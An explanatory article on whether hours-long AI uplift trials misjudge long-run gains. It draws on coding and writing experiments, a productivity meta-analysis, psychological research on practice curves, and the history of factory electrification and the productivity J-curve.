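# Do hours-long trials misjudge how much AI helps over months and years?

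## What an hours-long uplift trial measures

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes. Researchers usually measure it by giving an AI tool to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how the two groups do on the same work. Many of these trials last only minutes or hours, but their results inform judgements about work that takes months or years, such as building software, running a research programme or, in assessments of misuse, preparing a biological attack. Researchers disagree about how far a short trial can support such judgements. Some think it understates the gain because people and organisations need time to learn a new tool, while others think it overstates the gain because it ends before review, coordination and repair.

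The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" for this reason. It also lists conflicting uses of "uplift." For example, the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model.

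### Trials, control arms and estimands

A randomised trial assigns the AI tool to participants at random. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more able or more motivated than those who did not, and the gap between the groups would reflect this selection effect as well as the tool. The group without the tool, called the control arm, rarely works with no technology at all. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by the research institute RAND, found wide variation in what control arms may use. Some have only web search, while others have human experts or alternative software. The same AI tool will show a smaller uplift against a well-equipped control arm than against a poorly equipped one.

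An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, defined by whose performance is measured, on what, after how long, and compared with what. The idea is well established in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls for trial designers to define the estimand before they choose a method of calculation (the estimator) and obtain a number (the estimate). The distinction is useful for AI because an accurate estimate of how much a model speeds up newcomers on a one-hour task may be a poor estimate of how much it speeds up the same people after a year on a large project.

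External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other people, tasks, settings and systems. *Principles and Guidelines* lists short duration as a threat to external validity. Its example is a one-hour coding experiment, which cannot show whether workers build lasting skills or come to depend on the tool. The guidelines also give a template for a properly limited claim, which states the population, task, kind of AI access, size of the effect, comparison and study period.

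A staggered-adoption study follows real use for longer. Researchers track firms or people who adopt a tool at different dates, and compare how each changes after adopting it with how those still waiting change over the same period. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered this an underused opportunity, since companies often release products in phases. The comparison is close to an experiment if server capacity or geography determines when people get access, but the selection effect returns if the keenest users go first.

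### A session from start to finish

An uplift session is a sitting of minutes to hours in which trial participants do a set task with or without AI. An early coding trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), shows the usual steps. In May and June 2022, the researchers recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork. They randomly assigned 45 to a group with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer works, and 50 to a control group that could search the web as usual. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. Everyone then received the same assignment, a small web server in JavaScript, with twelve automatic tests. The clock started when a participant opened a personal copy of the assignment and stopped when the code passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within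 half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Where no automatic test exists, human graders score the result. In Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, experienced professionals graded press releases, short reports and delicate emails from one to seven without knowing who had used AI.

Much of the later research followed the pattern of these two experiments. Peng and colleagues found that participants took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Noy and Zhang tested 453 professionals in early 2023 and found that those with access to ChatGPT finished a task in 16 minutes, compared with 27 for the control group, and that the quality of their work was 18% higher.

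Such results are easiest to compare as a ratio:

uplift ratio = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means that AI slowed people down. The ratio is about 2.26 (160.89 ÷ 71.17) in the coding trial and about 1.7 in the writing experiment. Peng and colleagues describe the coding result as "55.8% faster", but 55.8% is the reduction in time. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can complete 126% more tasks in the same hours. A reduction by a share r corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − r). The 95% confidence interval in the coding trial runs from a 21% to an 89% reduction, which is a ratio of about 1.3 to about 9, so 2.26 is a loose estimate even of the speedup on that one task. It also covers only the 35 people in each group who finished. Because the ratio compares only times, the 1.7 does not include the 18% improvement in quality in the writing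 experiment.

Recent trials use the same design with much stronger models. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI access to a random subset of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. On tasks beyond the apprentices' training, productivity rose by 26 to 31 percentage points. In a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a ratio of 1.8. Because the control group also had AI, this ratio measures the gain from a newer model over an older one and isn't comparable to the coding trial's 2.26, which measures the gain from having AI at all.

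### What a session holds fixed

A session keeps three things constant that change in ordinary use, and one is the user's experience with the tool. The Copilot group had a one-minute video, and 68% of the people Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to had never used it. Most participants in a session are therefore at the start of their practice curve, which relates the amount of practice to the time a task takes or the errors made. The result leaves out whatever they would learn over the following months.

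The scope of the work is fixed too. In the coding trial, work ended when the twelfth test passed. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code or measure the time a teammate might have spent reviewing it, although review can become the step that limits a team's output. Noy and Zhang deliberately chose tasks that did not need precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They expect the direct effect in the real economy to be somewhat lower than in their trial, partly because people will have to check what the chatbot writes.

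Both experiments also left out the organisation around the user. Participants worked alone on tasks set by someone else, for bonuses tied directly to speed or quality, whereas salaried staff depend on colleagues and work towards promotion over years. Firms can also rearrange jobs and procedures around a new tool, but Noy and Zhang state that their experiment captured only the immediate effect, before any such adaptation.

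These omissions can make a session's estimate of long-run uplift too low or too high. It will be too low if people get better with practice and the session tested newcomers, and too high if checking and repair take up much of the time saved. The organisation can also increase or reduce the gain. Working out which of these errors is larger requires evidence from outside the session.

### Users today and users after years of practice

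The people who run uplift trials are aware of the problem. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

One interviewee, Expert A, described a frequent confusion between two questions that a study might address. One is how well people use AI for a task now. The other, which is often the relevant one for safety, is what happens if a company releases a model and people then become much better at using AI over the next few years. A session measures the uplift from a model at users' present level of tool skill, meaning skill at getting good work out of the AI system. A decision about release may depend on the uplift from that same model at a level of tool skill that few people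 have yet reached. Adding participants would make the estimate for present users more precise, but it would not measure the uplift at that higher level of skill.

Another interviewee, Expert L, expected little uplift in a complete novice but thought that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. Nobody in the interview study tested this expectation. In the trial with German apprentices, Brosch and colleagues found generally larger effects among apprentices with above-median AI literacy, which is consistent with Expert L's view. But AI literacy was not randomly assigned. Those apprentices may have been better at IT in other ways, so the difference does not show how much an average apprentice would gain from six months of practice.

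A study's horizon is the length of time over which people use the AI and researchers count the results. Readers sometimes cannot tell from published results what horizon a study covered. Expert D complained that the documents developers publish with their models often do not state whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

### What the programming studies show together

Programming has enough trials for researchers to pool them. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 effects from 14 studies of productivity and found an average effect of g = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. Researchers can use it to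 combine studies that measure different things, such as minutes per task and units of code submitted per week. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.33 means the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it.

Converting g into an uplift ratio requires the standard deviation. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes on average without AI. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes, a g of 0.33 means that AI saves 5 minutes, for a ratio of 1.09. If the standard deviation is 45 minutes, the same g means that AI saves 15 minutes, for a ratio of 1.33.

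Maier and colleagues also put the studies in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025, and recalculated the average each time they added one. It settled near 0.33. They suggest that neither the raw capability of models nor AI literacy may be the main driver of the gains. The stability does count against a simple story in which each year's publications reported larger gains than the last. It is weak evidence on anything further, for several reasons:

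- The order follows the date of publication and has nothing to do with how long the participants had used AI. Each study brought in its own users, so the sequence contains no learning curve.
- The models vary little. Nine of the studies have a named underlying model, and in six of them it is GPT-3 or a close relative. The search for studies ended in December 2025, before the coding agents of 2026.
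- A running average moves slowly by construction. If fifteen effects average 0.33 and all count equally, a sixteenth with a g of 1.0 raises the average only to 0.37.
- A change in the mix of studies can hide a trend. If later additions came more often from workplaces, where effects are smaller, they could have cancelled out a real improvement in the tools.

The average also hides very large differences. Maier and colleagues estimate that 99% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on their estimate of that variation, the true effect in a new setting would probably lie between roughly −0.6 and 1.25.

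The setting accounts for about a third of the differences between the studies' results. Laboratory experiments averaged 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01, and the last two figures are not reliably different from zero. This supports the view that short trials overstate the gain, but does not prove it. All seven laboratory studies measured the time to complete a task, whereas most of the others counted code submissions or lines of code, so part of the gap may come from measuring different things. Also, only three of the studies took place in companies.

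### Who relies on these numbers

Companies and governments use uplift studies to judge the risk of misuse. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and developers have tied their own safety commitments to evaluation results. The main concern is determined attackers, who may have months to prepare. Researchers cannot recruit them, so they study students or professionals instead. If a study underestimates uplift, a company could release a model with too few safeguards.

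A trial result that is too high costs employers more than one that is too low, because they pay for licences and plan staffing expecting more finished work over a year or longer. Maier and colleagues advise employers to be careful when applying experimental results to their own production.

Forecasters of AI research also need to know how much AI changes a researcher's total output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note on METR's site, Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. For an earlier note, METR (2026) used 5,305 records of work that seven staff members had done with the coding agent Claude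 Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time the staff actually spent and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13, which it treats as a soft upper bound on true uplift. The ratios cover only tasks for which staff had chosen to use the agent, and the time without AI is the model's estimate rather than a measurement from a control arm, as it would be in a trial.

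## The case for understatement: users are still learning the tool

The METR staff had collectively used their coding agent thousands of times, while the Copilot users in the trial by Peng and colleagues had only a short introduction to theirs. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the gap in practice illustrates why a short trial might understate uplift. People get faster at almost anything they repeat, and they improve most at the start. A session of a few hours therefore measures AI users while they are still improving quickly, and compares them with a control group using methods they have practiced for years.

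Users need time to find out what the AI can do, develop ways of prompting it and fit it into their existing work, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) contrasts users who keep asking the AI what to do next with users who propose a solution, justify it and ask for a critique. It suggests that short, example-based lessons could teach more users to propose and justify solutions.

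People who run trials notice that participants are inexperienced with AI. Many of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, said that participants with AI often "underuse" it compared with what researchers expect. This underuse is one source of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what its users get out of it. Some evidence from the workplace also points to later improvement. At a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

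### The power law of practice

How much a session misses depends on the shape of the practice curve. For decades, psychologists described it with the power law of practice:

T = A + B·N^(−a)

T is the time a task takes, and N is the amount of practice, counted in attempts or hours. A is the floor, a time that no amount of practice will beat. B is the extra time above the floor when N is 1, and a sets how quickly that extra time shrinks. Under this law, every doubling of practice removes the same share of the extra time. If a is 0.322, that share is 20%, so the second attempt cuts the extra time by a fifth, but someone who has made 100 attempts needs another 100 to cut what remains by a fifth.

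The law goes back to a 1926 experiment by Snoddy, in which people traced a maze while watching it in a mirror. If the floor is close to zero, plotting the logarithm of time against the logarithm of practice gives a straight line. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the law famous in a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), where they argued that it applies to "practice learning of all kinds" as well as to physical skills. The power law fitted better than its main rival, the exponential curve, in all 15 experiments they examined, which ranged from motor skills to memory and problem solving, as Evans, Brown and colleagues recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018).

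One of the longest practice curves comes from a task with ten lights and ten buttons. On each trial some of the lights came on, in one of 1,023 combinations, and the participant pressed the matching buttons. Response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) explain this curve by supposing that people store recurring patterns as "chunks", which they can process faster than the separate parts. The learner picks up chunks at a steady rate. The first chunks cover small patterns, such as two neighbouring lights, and save time at once because those patterns recur constantly. Later chunks cover larger patterns, which recur rarely, so they save time less often. A simulated learner built on these assumptions also produced a power-law curve.

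Skill with an AI tool may grow in a similar way. A user soon discovers the mistakes a model makes every day but could need months to encounter the rare ones. In an hours-long trial, users would then learn about the common mistakes but miss most of the rare ones.

Attempts are hard to count in real work because no two tasks are quite the same, but hours may be just as good a measure. In *Observation, description, and prediction of long-term learning on a keyboarding task*, hours of practice predicted typing speed as accurately as the number of trials did.

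### Individuals and averages

The 15 curves that Newell and Rosenbloom compared were averages over groups of people. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, fitted curves to individual learners instead, using 40 data sets with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. An exponential curve described the individuals better:

T = A + B·e^(−rN)

If learning is exponential, each hour of practice removes the same share of the gap between a user's current task time and the fastest time they can reach. Under a power law, it takes a doubling of practice to remove the same share each time, so users keep improving for years after exponential learning would be largely over.

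When people each learn exponentially, their average can seem to follow a power law. Suppose two people both start 40 minutes above their floor, and one loses half of the remaining excess every hour while the other loses 5%. After an hour they are 20 and 38 minutes above the floor, so their average has dropped 28%, from 40 to 29. Between hours 5 and 6 the average drops by only 7%, because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. By hour 10 it is dropping by about 5% an hour. The group's rate of learning seems to fall, as it would under a power law, although neither person's rate has changed.

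The correction also applies to mirror tracing, the task on which the law was first based. In *Snoddy (1926) revisited*, Stratton, Liu and colleagues had 16 adults practise the task for five days, with follow-ups a week and a month later. An exponential curve fitted individual learners' results best.

The right learning curve to use depends on what is being estimated. An employer who wants to know the total output of 500 staff can use the group average, regardless of the mix of fast and slow learners. An assessor of misuse is more concerned with one determined person, who may learn much faster than the group. If the average curve keeps rising slowly for a long time, it could overestimate by months how long that person takes to reach the full gain.

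Both laws assume that improvement is fastest at the very beginning. Evans and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding a delay, τ:

T = A + B·(τ + 1) ÷ (τ + e^(rN))

When τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential. When τ is large, the learner improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Evans and colleagues tested the formula on 17 data sets from the earlier survey, using a method that penalises a formula for being flexible enough to fit anything. The delayed exponential performed best on 11 data sets, the ordinary exponential on four, and a delayed power law on two, both from mental arithmetic. The standard power law did not perform best on any.

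The tasks in these experiments, such as searching a display, mental arithmetic and pressing keys in sequence, are much simpler than most work with AI. Practised participants typically needed between a third of a second and a few seconds per trial. No such body of evidence exists for people learning to use AI on work that takes hours. The experiments are useful mainly as a warning that several shapes of learning curve are plausible, including one in which a beginner shows almost no progress for some time.

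### What four hours of data leave open

An invented example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes without AI and 30 + 40·N^(−0.322) minutes with it, after N hours of practice with the tool. At hour 1 the assisted task takes 70 minutes, so the uplift ratio is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86, and AI appears to slow the worker down. At hour 4 it takes 55.6 minutes and the ratio is 1.08. At hour 64 it takes 40.5 minutes and the ratio is 1.48. The assisted time falls by about 14 minutes between hours 1 and 4, and by about another 15 over the next 60 hours.

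A trial that covered only the first four hours might not show even the ratio of 1.08. The assisted times at hours 1, 2, 3 and 4 average 61.4 minutes, a ratio of 0.98. Researchers who reported a single average would conclude that the tool made no difference, although it was already helping by the end of the session.

Other curves fit the same early data but give different later ratios. An exponential with the same 30-minute floor can pass through both early points (70 minutes at hour 1 and 55.6 minutes at hour 4), and its ratio at hour 64 is 2.0. An exponential with a 50-minute floor also fits both points exactly, but its ratio levels off at 1.2. The table adds a delayed exponential that starts from almost the same place (A = 30, B = 40, τ = 50, r = 0.2).

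| Assumed practice curve (invented) | Uplift at hour 1 | Hour 4 | Hour 16 | Hour 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, floor of 30 minutes | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Exponential, floor of 30 minutes | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Exponential, floor of 50 minutes | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Delayed exponential, floor of 30 minutes | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 2.00 |

The delayed curve causes the most trouble for a short trial. The ratio moves from 0.86 to 0.87 between hours 1 and 4, so a researcher who checked for learning within the session would reasonably report none. Nearly all of the improvement comes between hours 10 and 40.

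Measurements in a real trial are also far less exact than these. The confidence interval in the Copilot trial was wider than the spread of long-run results in the table. Testing the same people again at hour 16, after two working days, would help more than adding participants, because by then the fast exponential differs clearly from the other curves.

Even a correct guess at the floor may be of little practical use. The power law in the example also approaches a ratio of 2.0, but it takes about 23,000 hours to reach 1.9, which is more than ten years of full-time work. Someone who needs a figure for the next 12 months needs to know how fast people learn as well as how good they could become.

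### Changes of strategy

All of these curves describe people getting quicker at one way of doing a task, but people often improve by finding a different way. In experiments where participants repeatedly solved problems such as 45 × 27, they calculated the answers at first and later remembered them. A separate practice curve for each strategy fitted a person's times better than a single curve for the whole task. Participants typically switched between the strategies two or three times on the same problem.

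A better strategy can take someone far beyond what early practice would suggest. One student who practised memorising strings of digits went from 7 digits to 80 in about 250 hours, largely by learning to group the digits into meaningful units such as running times.

Changing technique can also make performance worse for a while. In *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice*, Suzuki and Ohnishi timed a student who assembled the same small Lego model 2,325 times over 12 days. Her time fell from 38.6 seconds to 2.83. A power law roughly fitted the curve, but it had 12 plateaus of more than 50 trials without a new best time, the longest lasting 606 trials. On the third day, her best times per session settled at about 4.4 seconds, then rose to 4.8 for three sessions before falling below 4. During this slowdown, she was changing how she held her left hand. She used the new grip in 11%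 of trials before the slowdown, 31% during it and 65% afterwards. Suzuki and Ohnishi attribute the slowdown to competition between the two grips.

After roughly an hour of practice on her first day, her best time was 5.98 seconds, so about nine-tenths of the total fall in her time had already happened. But an hour was not enough even on a task this simple, because she then halved her time over the following 11 days, and an uplift ratio would reflect that halving in full, however few seconds it saved.

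Computer users face a similar choice when a program offers a faster way of working, such as keyboard shortcuts instead of menus. In *Dips and Ceilings*, Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues (2011) represent the change as two practice curves, with a dip in performance between them when the user gives up a familiar method for one that is better in the long run. Their framework assumes this dip. They tested a system that shows the typed equivalent of each mouse action, and found only a small dip when people switched to typing commands.

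Their experiment gives clearer evidence of a different problem, that many users never switch. All 20 participants took up the new system within three trials, but none took up the shortcuts already built into the software. People tend to stay with a method that is good enough, especially if they expect the alternative to be hard to learn.

With AI, the equivalent step might be moving from asking for a paragraph or a function to handing over a whole report or program. A worker who takes this step during a trial may look slower for a few days, and if the trial ended then, it would understate the eventual gain. But a worker who has used a chatbot only to polish emails for a year has had no practice at delegating a report. A short trial may be about right for someone who never takes the step. The case for understatement needs evidence that ordinary users find the better strategies, not just that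 a few very skilled users do.

Training could make the step come sooner. Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear when experiments let people rest and teach them the best strategy at the start. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants should have AI training or prior experience when a trial is meant to find the most that a model could add. But when a model is new, nobody may yet know the best strategy to teach. Developers also replace models often, and habits that suited one may not suit the next, so users may never get 64 hours of practice with a tool that stays the same.

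### The control arm practises too

The example above kept unassisted work at 60 minutes throughout, which favours the case for understatement. Over several months, people without AI improve as well. The ratio then becomes:

uplift after N hours = time without AI after N hours ÷ time with AI after N hours

Uplift grows only while the time with AI falls by a larger percentage than the time without it. If practice cuts both groups' times by 30%, the ratio of their times stays the same, and the short trial's estimate of uplift was correct.

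Whether AI's benefit grows over time depends largely on whether users have more room to improve their tool skill than their task skill, which is their skill at the work itself, with or without AI. An experienced professional who is new to AI has a lot of tool skill to gain but little task skill. A newcomer to the profession has a lot of task skill to gain, and the AI may provide some of what they would have learned from experience. The next table gives invented figures for both people.

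| Invented case | Hour 1: minutes without and with AI | Uplift | Hour 64: minutes without and with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional, new to AI | 60 and 70 | 0.86 | 54 and 40.5 | 1.33 |
| Newcomer, with AI replacing experience | 120 and 60 | 2.00 | 60 and 45 | 1.33 |

The professional's time falls by 42% with AI and by 10% without it, so uplift rises. The newcomer also gets better at using the AI, but their time falls by 25% with it and by 50% without it, so uplift shrinks. Both end with an uplift of 1.33, which a trial at hour 1 would have badly understated for the professional and badly overstated for the newcomer.

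The same applies to Expert L's suggestion that a novice might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. To measure the uplift, researchers would have to compare this person with someone who spent the same six months learning the task without AI.

There is good evidence that AI sometimes replaces experience. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews several studies in which the least experienced workers gained most. In customer support, an assistant trained on successful agents' conversations helped novices most. Among e-commerce sales agents, the inexperienced gained nearly six times as much as the experienced. If today's novices come to resemble today's veterans, they will gain less from AI as they learn the job. But the novices and veterans are different people, and the veterans may have stayed in the job because they were good at it from the start.

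A METR trial with experienced programmers supports the same conclusion. The developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best, although METR calls this evidence moderate. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project, estimated that AI saved three hours on the job. Another said that AI could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of very specialised code. These tools were much weaker than the agents of 2026, so the 19% is out of date, but a better model does not remove the developers' advantage on code they know well.

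On other tasks the user has to judge which of the AI's suggestions to accept. *Verified, not generated* finds that this was common in studies where AI widened the gap between people or did harm. For example, consultants were less likely to reach the right answer with AI on a problem beyond the model's ability. Practice with the tool should help most on such tasks, because a large part of the skill is knowing when to distrust it. But knowing the subject well also makes bad answers easier to spot, so people may get better at assisted work because they have learned the tool, the task or both.

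AI can change how quickly people learn a task. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), university students with AI learned more in the same amount of time and kept an advantage on unassisted tests a week later. The same paper cites a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Because these results are mixed, researchers cannot assume that the AI group and the control group learn the work at the same speed.

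If workers' unassisted skill fades, the ratio of their time without AI to their time with it can rise even if they work no faster. Suppose a worker takes 60 minutes to do a task without AI at the start of a year. After a year of using AI, the same worker takes 45 minutes with it and 75 without it, while a colleague who has worked without AI all year takes 54. Comparing the worker with and without AI at the end of the year gives 75 ÷ 45, or 1.67, which measures how much the worker has come to depend on the tool. Comparing the worker with the colleague gives 54 ÷ 45, or 1.2, which is the uplift from a year of access. In METR's trial, each developer did some tasks with AI and others without, and METR's report warns that fading skills could inflate the apparent speedup of heavy users. A year-long trial with that design would yield 1.67. Researchers would need a separate control group that went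 without AI for the whole year to measure the 1.2.

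## The argument from electrification and computers: organisations adapt slowly

Even a year-long trial with a separate control group can miss part of AI's long-run effect, because the employer may change nothing except who has the tool. Jobs, procedures and deadlines then still suit people who work without AI. Some economists who study earlier technologies argue that the largest gains come when firms redesign these things, and that this can take decades. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this argument in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), which compares the slow effect of computers on productivity with that of electric motors.

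### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity changed this arrangement in stages.

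Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. Early adopters mostly put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines, so a department could start and stop on its own. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor and the shafts were removed. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, mainly because it could require five to seven times as much motor capacity.

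Energy savings were a small part of the benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was at most 0.75% of total cost. Unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and use floor space that the shafts had made awkward. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports of often getting 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These were adopters' own estimates, but the gains are far larger than any possible saving on coal. A trial that replaced an engine with a motor and measured only fuel use would have shown a real saving but missed most of the benefit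 of electricity.

National productivity figures rose much later. The table shows the share of factory power that was electric alongside growth in output per hour. The shares come from Devine and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), and the growth is calculated from an index that Devine reproduces.

| Year | Share of power for driving machinery that was electric | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
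|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied half the power in American factories, yet output per hour had grown no faster than in the age of steam. Its growth then sped up, as did growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. David and Wright estimate that TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

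They attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered building had little reason to pull it down, and adding motors to the old equipment gave only some of the benefit. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could build single-storey factories around unit drive. David found that the growth of electric-motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity.

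The labour market changed too. The United States closed off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the surge needed both the new factories and the new labour market, so the full 72% in the table should not be credited to motors alone.

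### Late adoption or late gains

National figures can rise slowly even when each factory gains soon after it adopts a technology. Suppose electrification raises a factory's output by 25% within months, and the share of factories using it matches electricity's share of power in the table. The average gain across all factories is then about 1% in 1899, 6% in 1909 and 20% in 1929. The average takes decades to rise because most owners adopt late.

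If adopters needed years to learn how to use electricity, a short trial with a new adopter would have understated the eventual gain. If adopters gained quickly but most owners bought late, the trial could have been accurate for adopters, and a forecaster would have needed a separate estimate of how many owners would adopt.

Recent research with more detailed data suggests that the gains came faster. *Powering Up Productivity* uses data on industries within US counties from 1890 to 1940, and compares them by how much energy they needed before electrification and how close they were to early hydroelectric plants. The gains in labour productivity were "rapid and long-lasting", and organisational changes came soon after electrification. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* examines individual manufacturers in North Carolina in the early 1900s. Those that electrified raised their productivity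 and output relative to those that did not, and problems with power transmission and finance appear to have delayed adoption.

These findings weaken the claim that reorganisation has to take a generation, but reorganisation may still matter. The factories in *Powering Up Productivity* did reorganise, and part of their gains may have come from doing so. A trial run in the old layout would have missed any gains that came from reorganising.

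### Computers and investment that the accounts leave out

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that one could see the "computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but slowed again about a decade later.

Studies of individual firms suggested that computers were only a small part of what firms invested in when they computerised. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) compared companies' stock-market values with the assets on their books and found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. Investors would not pay that much for the hardware alone, so the usual interpretation is that firms with many computers also had valuable assets missing from their balance sheets, such as trained staff and redesigned procedures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of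 roughly $4 to $20, and well-run firms, which investors would value more highly anyway, may have bought more computers. But later work also found that the benefit of technology depended on how a firm was organised. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that forecasting software raised productivity only in plants set up to make large volumes of a few products.

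*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned this idea into a model. A productivity J-curve is a dip in measured productivity while firms invest in reorganising around a technology, followed by a rise. The paper's example, a company that moves its customers to online ordering, is easiest to follow with invented figures.

The company has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them build the ordering system, rewrite procedures and teach customers to use it, and sales fall to $9 million. The company seems 10% less productive because the accounts do not record the ten workers' output, an asset that costs $1 million a year to build. In year 3 the ten return to their old jobs, and the new system raises sales to $10.6 million. The company now seems 6% more productive than at the start. But the $2 million system will be obsolete after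 four years of use, so the company is using up $0.5 million of it a year, which the accounts do not record as an input.

| Invented company, per year | Before | Years 1–2 | Years 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10m | $9m | $10.6m |
| Unmeasured output (the system being built) | 0 | $1m | 0 |
| Cost of workers | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Unmeasured input (the system being used up) | 0 | 0 | $0.5m |
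| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Corrected productivity | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Measured productivity is too low while the company is building the system and too high afterwards. The errors cancel out if the company then renews the system at a steady rate. With five workers always assigned to this, the company would create and use up $0.5 million of hidden assets each year, and both measures would come to about 100.7.

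For a whole economy, the same reasoning gives the error in measured TFP growth:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

λ/z is the total value created by each dollar of visible investment, including the hidden part, and zI/Y is visible investment as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each visible dollar comes with two hidden ones, so that λ/z is 3, and visible investment is 2% of output. If investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, true growth exceeds measured growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later drops to 5% while the stock is growing by 15%, measured growth is 0.4 points too high.

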